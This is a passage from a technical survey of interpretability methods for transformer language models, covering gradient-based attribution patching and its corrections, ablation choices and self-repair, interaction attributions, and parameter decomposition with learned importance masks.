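GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important MLP neurons that the plain estimate had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, a sign of strong cancellation, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why the plain estimate missed it.

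GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention activations and plain attribution patching for neurons. All of these versions can miss effects, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining activations and calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect still undetected.

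### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients take the gradient at several points between the two prompts and average the results. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, does this by gradually moving the embeddings from the counterfactual prompt $x^*$ to the clean prompt $x$. For a single activation, the same idea gives

$$\hat I(z_t) = (z^*_t - z_t)^\top\, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} \nabla_{z_t} M\Big(x^* + \tfrac{k}{Z}(x - x^*)\Big)$$

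where $Z$ is the number of steps, often five. In the softmax example, suppose the key's score rises evenly from 0 to 10 along this path. Gradients at scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 predict a change of 0.25 in the attention weight, half the true value but far better than 0.00045. Gradients at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 predict 0.499, which is almost exactly right. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends these midpoints in place of the endpoints in the original implementation, since they cost nothing extra and the error shrinks faster as the number of steps grows.

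Averaging is necessary when the output measure is the KL divergence from the clean run. That divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is also zero and plain attribution patching scores every activation zero. *Beyond Patching* notes that KL divergence is otherwise a natural choice, because researchers usually use it to evaluate the finished circuit.

EAP-IG's averaged gradient can also be inaccurate for a single position. The method moves the embeddings at all positions together, so the gradient at position 3 comes partly from runs in which positions 2 and 9 have also changed. The result may therefore differ from the effect of patching position 3 alone.

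In practice, the averaged version, EAP-IG, usually performs better than plain edge attribution patching. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a model's estimate toward it. EAP-IG gave more faithful circuits than the plain method in seven of eight comparisons. On prompts with a low anchor, the plain method's faithfulness score fell from 0.939 in base Qwen to 0.862 in the instruction-tuned version, and from 0.958 to 0.840 in Llama. EAP-IG scored above 0.91 in every instruction-tuned setting.

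In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how much each position contributes at each layer. They tested four models, sliding a ten-word window along eight texts so that the same words appeared at every position in the window. In early layers, the last two words accounted for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the total. Their share grew with depth, and in the final layer almost all of the total came from the last word. The pattern was nearly identical across texts, even with the words scrambled.

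Part of this trend follows from the architecture, because only the final position can affect the prediction after the last attention layer. By then, that position's residual stream may hold information from much earlier words, so the result does not mean the prediction depends only on the last word.

### Replacing the gradient

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward through the network, as gradient computation does, but uses special rules for the nonlinear parts. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the resulting coefficients. Linear layers keep the ordinary gradient. The rule for normalization layers treats the denominator as a constant. For an activation function such as GELU, which computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, the rule treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so the coefficient is $\Phi(x)$ instead of the true derivative. Like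 standard attribution patching, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. The table gives the correlation for attribution patching, followed by the correlation for their method, in four of the eight models:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
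| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The gains for MLP outputs in GPT-2 are dramatic, but neither method tracks exact patching closely in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models.

The experiment behind these correlations did not test the problem of saturated attention, because it scored the outputs of attention layers and not their queries and keys. Relevance propagation has a rule for attention that treats the attention weights as constants. This rule keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, but it removes the query-key route, so every query and key would get a score of zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use this rule in their experiments.

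### Redundant positions

Even an exact softmax can hide the importance of a key if the head reads the same information from two places. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of $M$ with respect to the attention weight $A_{t,s}$. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient for the attention score:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_{t,s}} = A_{t,s} \sum_{s' \neq s} A_{t,s'}\,(g_s - g_{s'})$$

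If all the positions that receive substantial attention contribute equally, the differences are zero and the gradient is close to zero. Suppose three positions have attention scores of 10, 10 and 0, and their values would add 1, 1 and 0 to a logit. The head adds almost exactly 1. Lowering the first score to 0 changes almost nothing, because its attention shifts to the second position. Lowering both scores to 0 reduces the contribution to 0.67.

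Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. AtP\* can't correct for it because exact patching of a single key shows no effect either.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass in three ways. It computes the gradient of a flatter softmax, with all scores divided by 2, so that more positions influence the result. It also holds the normalization denominators fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the input. The flatter softmax only partly corrects for saturation. With scores of 10 and 0, it raises the predicted change in the attention weight from 0.00045 to at most 0.07, well below the actual change of 0.5.

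Edin and colleagues explain the halving with an example in which the query and key both depend on one number, $X = 3$. The query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$, so their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key.

When the query and key come from different positions that both hold the number 3, removing it at the key's position alone lowers the product by 180. Halving the gradient then gives the wrong attribution for that position, although it gives the right total when the input changes at both. Edin and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a component may contribute much more to the query than to the key.

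GIM can also score input tokens. One test, comprehensiveness, measures how much removing the highest-scoring tokens lowers the model's prediction. On a question-answering dataset with Llama-3.2 1B, GIM scored 0.69, AttnLRP (a form of relevance propagation designed for attention) scored 0.66, integrated gradients scored 0.20, and multiplying the gradient by the input scored 0.18. Removing the fixed normalization lowered GIM's score to 0.36, and removing the halving lowered it to 0.45. The flatter softmax, the correction aimed specifically at attention, mattered least of the three in these tests. Removing it lowered the score only to 0.68, and for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on a fact-checking dataset, removing it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.62.

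### Benchmark results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on four tasks and four language models. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better.

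The CPR averages below come from Edin and colleagues and cover eleven combinations of task and model. The CMD scores come from Mueller and colleagues and cover the indirect-object task:

| Method | Average CPR | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GIM | 2.13 | – | – |
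| Exact edge patching | – | 0.02 | 0.49 |

A CPR above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model on average, which they can do by leaving out components that favor the wrong answer. GIM's high CPR is therefore evidence that it separates helpful components from harmful ones. Edin and colleagues found GIM about as good as EAP-IG on CMD, so its advantage does not extend to reproducing the full model's behavior.

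Exact edge patching did much worse than its approximations in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also note a more fundamental limitation, which is that it measures each edge alone, while testing a circuit means ablating many edges together. High correlations with activation patching, like those in the previous table, therefore don't guarantee a good circuit.

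The benchmark defines its circuits as heads, MLP layers and the edges between them, without positions. Its scores measure how well methods rank components overall, but not whether they assign an effect to the right token.

### Stopped gradients

An ordinary gradient adds up the effects along every path from one node to another. An edge in the graph should include only the effect that does not pass through any other node, since the other nodes have edges of their own. Suppose $b = 2a$ and $c = 3a + 4b$. The full gradient of $c$ with respect to $a$ is 11, which combines a direct effect of 3 with an indirect effect of $2 \times 4 = 8$. Stopping the gradient at $b$ means treating $b$ as a constant in the backward pass, which leaves an edge of strength 3 from $a$ to $c$. The path through $b$ accounts for the remaining 8.

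The choice of stopping points determines which routes an edge can contain. Ameisen and colleagues, whose graphs freeze the attention weights, in effect stop the gradient there, so only the value route remains. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of the weight matrices, as its nodes. It scores the edge from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ as

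$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent's activation at a particular position and $g_{c'}$ its causal importance, a learned score from 0 to 1 for how far the model needs it there. The star means that the gradient stops at all subcomponents other than the source.

Query and key matrices have subcomponents too, so these graphs can include the query-key route. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the strongest contribution to "her" comes from a subcomponent of an attention output matrix at "lost". The strongest edges into that subcomponent come from a key subcomponent and a value subcomponent at "princess". The value subcomponent carries the information that the person is female, and the key subcomponent is part of a general tendency to attend to the previous token. An edge from a key subcomponent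 still passes through the softmax, so saturation can make it look weaker than it is.

Stopping gradients also does not make the result more general, because the derivative depends on one prompt's attention weights and neuron activations, which change with the text. Replacing "princess" with "prince" and "her" with "his" left 95 of the 150 subcomponents in the first graph at the same positions in the second. The other 55 included the subcomponents that had carried the information about gender from "princess" to "lost". Changing two words can therefore alter the part of the graph that distinguishes the two answers.

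### Tokens that matter only together

Suppose a model's output rises by 1 only when both of two tokens are present, so that $M = xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are each 1 if the corresponding token is present and 0 if it is absent. If the clean prompt contains neither token, both gradients are zero, so attribution patching gives each token a score of 0, although adding both would raise the output by 1. If the clean prompt contains both tokens, each gets a score of −1. The scores add up to −2, but removing both tokens lowers the output by only 1.

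MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the interaction a term of its own. They take the output on the actual prompt and subtract what the average output and the separate contributions of the two inputs already explain. For independent inputs, the remainder is

$$M(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}M(x',y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}M(x,y') + \mathbb{E}_{x',y'}M(x',y')$$

This quantity is zero whenever the inputs' effects add. For $M = xy$ it equals $(x - \mathbb{E}x')(y - \mathbb{E}y')$, or 0.25 if both tokens are present here and each occurs in half of all texts. For a check that takes less compute, MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating several components together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects.

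Whether two components interact can depend on the scale used to measure the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example in which the model assigns the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 on the prompt "< u , v". Ablating one important subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, ablating another lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The separate drops in probability add up to 0.693, but the joint drop is only 0.501, which makes the two subcomponents look partly redundant. In log-odds, however, the separate drops add up to 3.19 and the joint drop is 3.22, so there is almost no interaction.

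Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, propose to explain the attribution scores themselves. For an input with two tokens, they compute the score of token $i$ twice, once with token $j$ present and once with $j$ masked. The difference is the meta-attribution from $j$ to $i$, and the score with $j$ masked is what $i$ contributes alone. With more tokens, they average this difference over all subsets of the others, using the weights of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The meta-attributions to $i$ and its own contribution add up to its original score. Meta-attributions can be asymmetric, since $j$ may affect the score of $i$ more than $i$ affects the score of $j$.

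The method can use any attribution score, but its success depends on which one is used. The table below applies it to three simple functions. Both tokens are present, so $x = y = 1$, and masking a token sets its value to 0. In the second function, either token is enough, just as a single French word can reveal the language of a sentence. The third function, like the first, requires both tokens, but it passes their sum through the logistic function $\sigma$, which is equivalent to a softmax over two positions.

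| Output | Attribution score | Score of $x$ | $x$ alone | Added by $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ | Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x + y - xy$ | Gradient × input | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $\sigma(20(x + y - 1.5))$ | Gradient × input | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| $\sigma(20(x + y - 1.5))$ | Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

For $xy$, the meta-attribution correctly assigns the whole score to the interaction. In the redundant case, it shows that the gradient's score of 0 is the sum of 1 and −1. But it fails on the saturated function, where removing either token lowers the output from 0.99995 to 0.00005. The gradient there is tiny both with and without $y$, so the difference is zero. Dividing the integrated-gradients score instead solves this problem.

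Baniecki and colleagues also tested a small transformer that adds integers. For an input containing −5, AttnLRP assigned opposite-signed scores to the minus sign and the digit 5, which is hard to interpret on its own. In the meta-attributions, the presence of the minus sign raised the 5's score by 5.38. A version based on Shapley values attributed most of the 5's score to its interaction with the minus sign.

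For each target token, exact meta-attributions require scores for every subset of the other tokens. A nine-token prompt has 256 such subsets per target, and each additional token doubles that number. Long prompts therefore require sampling or treating whole phrases as single units.

Meta-attributions between tokens also do not identify which heads combined the tokens. Unpack, the path-listing method of Chen and colleagues, keeps this information because it scores a token by summing the signed scores of all paths from that token to the answer. On indirect-object prompts, it can separate the paths by which the second mention of a name suppresses the prediction of that name.

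## Ablation at one position and at all positions

Ablation means removing part of a model and measuring how the output changes. It measures the effect of the removal directly, whereas a gradient can only estimate it by extrapolating from very small changes. Researchers use the word "ablation" for several different interventions, which can lead to different conclusions about the same mechanism.

### Four interventions on the induction mechanism

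Four interventions are common:

- removing a component's output at one position
- removing its output at every position
- blocking attention between two chosen positions, by setting their score to minus infinity before the softmax
- deleting a piece of the weights, which then has no effect at any position of any text

In the cat prompt, the previous-token head marks position 3 as following "cat", and the induction head at position 9 finds this mark and copies "sat". Suppose again that the induction head gives position 3 a score of 4 and the other eight positions a score of 0. Suppose also that each token's value would add 5 to that token's own logit if it had all the attention. The table shows what the induction head then adds to the logits of "sat" and of "cat", which occurs at positions 2 and 9:

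| Intervention | "sat" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.36 | 0.16 |
| Remove the previous-token head's output at position 9 | 4.36 | 0.16 |
| Remove the previous-token head's output at position 3, or everywhere | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Remove the induction head's output at position 9, or everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Block the induction head at position 9 from reading position 3 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Delete the piece of the induction head's value matrix that reads "sat" | 0 | 0.16 |

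Removing the previous-token head everywhere shows that it matters, but not that it matters at position 3. Only the separate removals show that.

The induction head still runs when attention to position 3 is blocked. The softmax redistributes that attention among the other eight positions, so the head now favors "cat", which occurs twice. The logit difference between "sat" and "cat" falls from 4.20 to −1.25, whereas removing the head's whole output lowers it only to 0. Deleting the piece of the value matrix doesn't change the attention pattern. If that piece reads only "sat", deleting it also has no effect on a prompt about a cat that slept.

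*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares removing induction heads completely with blocking only their attention to tokens that followed an earlier match. If both reduce performance by similar amounts, the heads probably contribute mainly through the induction pattern.

Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways of removing a head at every position. In a full ablation, all later components can respond to the removal. In a pattern-preserving ablation, later heads keep their original attention patterns, and only the vectors they output can change. Their main tables report only pattern-preserving ablations. On the cat prompt, this kind of ablation should show a large effect for the induction head but almost none for the previous-token head, because that head works by changing the induction head's attention.

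### A head without queries and keys

Deleting a head's whole query matrix does not switch the head off. If the queries have no bias terms, every query becomes zero, and so does every attention score. The softmax then gives all available positions the same weight, and the head outputs the average of their values:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{t}\, W_O \sum_{s \le t} v_s$$

Deleting the key matrix has the same result. Rotary embeddings make no difference, because rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero. In the example, the induction head would give each of the nine positions 11 percent of its attention, adding 0.56 to the logit of "sat" and 1.11 to the logit of "cat". Removing the previous-token head's output gives the same numbers, because in both cases nothing distinguishes position 3 from the others.

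The damage depends on the position. Without its query matrix, the previous-token head would still give "cat" a third of its attention at position 3, but at position 900 it would give the previous token only 1/900 of its attention. A head that already spreads its attention almost evenly would hardly change at any position.

Christensen and Smith (2025) encountered this problem in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, when they split a transformer's weights into small pieces and counted how many were active. A head with no active query or key pieces still runs, with uniform attention, so they did not compare the size of their result with those of pruning methods, which remove parts of a model.

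Other studies use uniform attention on purpose. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes its intervention as mean-ablating heads, but it replaces their attention weights with uniform ones and leaves their values in place. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) sets attention scores to their mean for mean ablation, which also gives uniform attention if the mean covers a whole row. For zero ablation it sets the scores to minus infinity. If it does this to a whole row, the softmax is zero divided by zero, and the result depends on the software. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets the attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the head outputs zero. All three studies report ablating heads, but their results are not directly comparable.

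### Choosing a replacement

An experimenter who removes a component's output must replace it with something. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimizes the model's loss. The paper notes that zero is an arbitrary choice because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a component.

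Mean and resample ablation remove information that varies between prompts but keep information that is the same in all of them. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". The only information the model uses from one of its connections is the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Resampling the connection therefore changes nothing, while zeroing it destroys the information. Three automatic search methods based on resampling seemed to make mistakes when compared with the circuit that zero ablation requires, but scored perfectly against the circuit that resampling requires.

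The effect of mean ablation also depends on which positions the mean covers. Suppose a component outputs 10 at position 1 of every ten-token prompt and 0 at the other nine positions. Averaging each position separately gives means of 10 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere, so the ablation changes nothing. The mean over all positions is 1, and using it lowers the output at position 1 by 9 and raises it by 1 everywhere else. Ablating with the overall mean therefore removes whatever depends only on position, which separate means would preserve.

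Using a separate mean for each position makes sense only if a position has the same role in every prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store", a previous-token head records at "went" that the token before it was "John". Averaging over prompts that differ only in their names removes the particular name but keeps the information that it was a name. If the sentences have different structures, the same position may follow a verb in one and a preposition in another, and the average mixes these together. Using a separate mean for each role would avoid this. Wang and colleagues computed a mean for each position, with about seven prompts for each sentence template.

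When Miller and colleagues retested that circuit, its score rose with the number of prompts in the average. The score was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every position instead of only the positions the circuit specified. Ablating connections at the specified positions, which best matches the proposed mechanism, gave a median score well above 100 percent.

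The choice of replacement can matter even more when researchers keep only a circuit and replace the outputs of everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), predictions survived this test in 33 percent of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3 percent when they were resampled outputs. The higher figure is not good evidence for the circuit, because zeroing the rest of the model also removes components that lower the right answer's logit. That logit can then be higher than in the intact model.

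Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. Let $a$ be an activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ its value on the counterfactual prompt and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the counterfactual value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −5 on the true statement, far beyond a swap, and a dose of 5 on the false one, which strengthens the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. With zero, mean or resample ablation, the data determine the dose, so it varies between pairs of prompts.

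The choice of replacement value may matter less for weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights in Gemma-3 1B with either zeros or the average of the whole matrix and got nearly the same results, because those averages are close to zero. Using the average of each row or column caused more variation in the generated text.

### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement, ablation can understate a component's importance, because later components may respond in ways that offset the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as

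$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed middle layers, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that such self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

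Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They estimate that perhaps 30 percent of it comes from the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow:

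$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, the head directly adds 0.25 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.255, so removing this helpful head raises the right answer's logit by 0.045. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where normalization is the only possible source of self-repair.

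In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) identified some of the heads that take over in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for some of the repair.

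Gong and colleagues' method measures each head's ablation effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect increases with the removal. It scored 0.941 at finding the known backups, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

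Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carry about half of the signal. Many later neurons and directions act as counterweights, which oppose this signal in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, and an ablation study would record this as repair. For a later direction $r$, they describe its contribution as

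$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the main signal, and a negative $\gamma_r$ indicates a counterweight. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2 9B went from lowering the right answer's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the experimenters weakened and then reversed the signal. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, probably in part because swapping in another natural value need not shorten the residual stream as a removal does.

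The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because a head can help in the intact model and still have a negative slope, so that it helps more once the signal is gone. Gong and colleagues found that the backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and that their response grew gradually as more name movers were removed. This suggests a connection that was already active more than one that the ablation switched on. However, Ahmad and colleagues established their rule mainly on one task and at one answer position. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed it.

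Induction heads are also hard to study one at a time. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* found that removing one of them from Llama-3.1-8B had little effect, while removing more than three effectively disabled pattern detection. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing each model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the gain from repetition.

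In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. This suggests that much of the compensation came through the query-key route, with later heads attending to "Sally" when the steered heads no longer did.

### No effect at any single position

A component can also seem unimportant because the prompt lacks the positions where it acts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied how Gemma-2 2B learns rules such as "the third word repeats the first" from examples. Abstraction heads act at the last word of each example, while induction and retrieval heads act at the end of the question. Changing the abstraction heads can therefore have no effect in a prompt with no examples.

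Wessel then supplied the rule directly by adding a vector to the residual stream at the end of such prompts. This raised accuracy from 1 to 86 percent. Zeroing the retrieval heads at that position cut it to 13 percent, but zeroing the induction heads cut it only to 65 percent. For the rule "the third word repeats the second", zeroing the induction heads had no effect. The added vector had already provided what the induction heads normally contribute, so the model may still need them when it has to learn the rule from examples.

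In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. They corrupted its input and then restored the original activations at one position at a time, which is the reverse of ablation but raises the same problem. With one row to predict, the sequence had 265 positions. Restoring the last one, which holds that row's label token, recovered 100 percent of the effect, and restoring any other recovered a negligible amount at most. With 64 rows to predict, the sequence had 328 positions, and restoring any single one recovered little.

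Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging over the 64 rows. If each prediction depended entirely on a different position, restoring one position would recover only about 1/64, or 1.6 percent, of the average effect, so the average would hide each prediction's dependence on a single position. The corruption also changed the average output only slightly in the 64-row test, so any recovery percentage is unreliable. Scoring each row separately would test more directly whether the computation is local.

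In another task, the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 features. Restoring any single block of features recovered almost nothing in any of the 18 layers, as expected, since the answer depends on all of them. Removing one attention head at the most important layer still changed the predictions by 0.074 standard deviations, so at least some components had a measurable role.

Edin and colleagues compare redundancy to a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot and either shot is fatal, stopping just one saves nobody, so both look innocent. Testing in the other direction, by letting only one soldier shoot, reveals the truth. But some mechanisms escape both tests. Suppose an output is 1 when enough positions hold a certain piece of information and 0 otherwise:

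| The output is 1 if the information is at | Remove it from one position | Restore it at one position |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two positions | 0 | +1 |
| Both of two positions | −1 | 0 |
| At least two of three positions | 0 | 0 |

Each removal starts with the information present at every listed position, and each restoration starts with it absent from all of them. In the last row, removing or restoring the information at any single position has no effect, although the output depends entirely on the three positions. Finding no effect at any single position therefore rules out only mechanisms in which one position is necessary or sufficient on its own, and only for the chosen replacement and output measure.

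Removing the information from all positions at once takes a single run and would reveal the mechanism in the last row, but not which positions it uses. Finding those positions requires testing them in groups. A sequence of 328 positions has 53,628 pairs, and a mechanism that still works without any two positions would require testing 5.8 million groups of three.

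## Splitting weights into parts with an importance at each position

Ablating one head in GPT-2 small removes the effect of nearly 200,000 weights. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simple parts that are much smaller than a head, and learns how important each part is at each position in a text.

The parts are rank-one matrices called subcomponents, and together they add up to the original matrix:

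$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

At position $t$, subcomponent $c$ computes a single number, $v_c^\top x_t$, called its activation, and adds that multiple of the direction $u_c$ to the matrix's output. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture, and training keeps it small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, because a matrix can hold more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

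A matrix can be split into such subcomponents in infinitely many ways. The method looks for a split in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible at each position. It therefore gives every subcomponent $c$ a causal importance $g_{t,c}$ at every position $t$. An importance of 0 means that weakening or removing the subcomponent at that position should not change the model's output, and an importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must be kept at full strength. A separate neural network, the importance function, is trained alongside the subcomponents to predict these values from the model's activations.

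*Interpretability in Parameter Space* used larger parts that spanned the whole network, and chose the active ones by their gradient attributions. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, instead used rank-one parts with learned importances. In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a further version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

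### Masks between the importance and 1

To test the importances, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_{t,c} = g_{t,c} + (1 - g_{t,c})\, r_{t,c}, \qquad 0 \le r_{t,c} \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1. If its importance is 0.3, the mask can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and if its importance is 0, anything from 0 to 1. The masked matrix at position $t$ is then

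$$W'_t = \sum_c m_{t,c}\, u_c v_c^\top$$

plus a masked version of $\Delta$, whose importance is always 0. Each position gets its own masks, so during this test the model does not apply the same weights everywhere. Training adjusts the subcomponents and importances until the masked model's predictions stay close to the original ones at all positions, as measured by KL divergence. A penalty keeps the importances low. A second penalty falls on subcomponents that the model needs very often, because a single rank-one matrix can otherwise combine two unrelated mechanisms that are never in use at the same position.

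A simpler test would set every mask equal to its importance, but a useless decomposition could pass it. Such a decomposition could have one part for each training text, designed only to produce the right output on that text, with an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Its output would be perfect on every training text, although the parts would have nothing to do with how the model works. Letting the other masks vary would make it fail, because the parts made for other texts would switch partly on and distort the output. In tests with half to four times the usual number of available subcomponents, VPD consistently used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 of them, while transcoders used more features whenever more were available.

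Masks with random values of $r$ can miss large errors. Suppose 200 subcomponents have an importance of 0 at some position, and half of them add 0.1 to a logit while the other half subtract 0.1. Removing all 200 leaves the logit unchanged. Random masks typically shift it by about 0.4, since most of the errors cancel, but removing only the 100 that subtract raises it by 10. VPD therefore trains with both random masks and adversarial masks, found by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

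An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict. A model with many overlapping mechanisms produces a little interference from the mechanisms not in use, and an optimizer can always pick out the interference that points in one direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore makes the adversary reuse its values of $r$ across texts. In training, the values carry over from one batch of texts to the next, and in evaluation one set has to serve a whole batch. Because interference varies from text to text, the same values can't exploit it everywhere, but they can still expose a systematic flaw in the decomposition, which shows up on many texts.

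### Why one position is not enough

Early importance functions were computed separately at each position. Christensen and Smith use the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" to illustrate the problem. At "manager", an attention head may depend on the value from the second "bank" but not the first. A subcomponent of the value matrix that responds to "bank" is then important at the second "bank" and unimportant at the first. If the two positions have the same activations, a function that takes only one position at a time as input has to assign them the same importance.

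Christensen and Smith therefore put a small attention network, with one layer and one head, in front of the importance function, so that the score at each position can depend on the other positions. They tested it on a toy model with two attention layers of one head each. Every training sequence consists of random tokens, with a special token *s* somewhere in the middle and again at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the first *s*, which they call *m*. This is the induction task from the cat prompt, with *s* in place of "cat" and *m* in place of "sat".

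At *m*, the first head should therefore read from the first *s*, and at the final *s*, the second head should read from *m*. The table shows how many subcomponents of each matrix were active on average:

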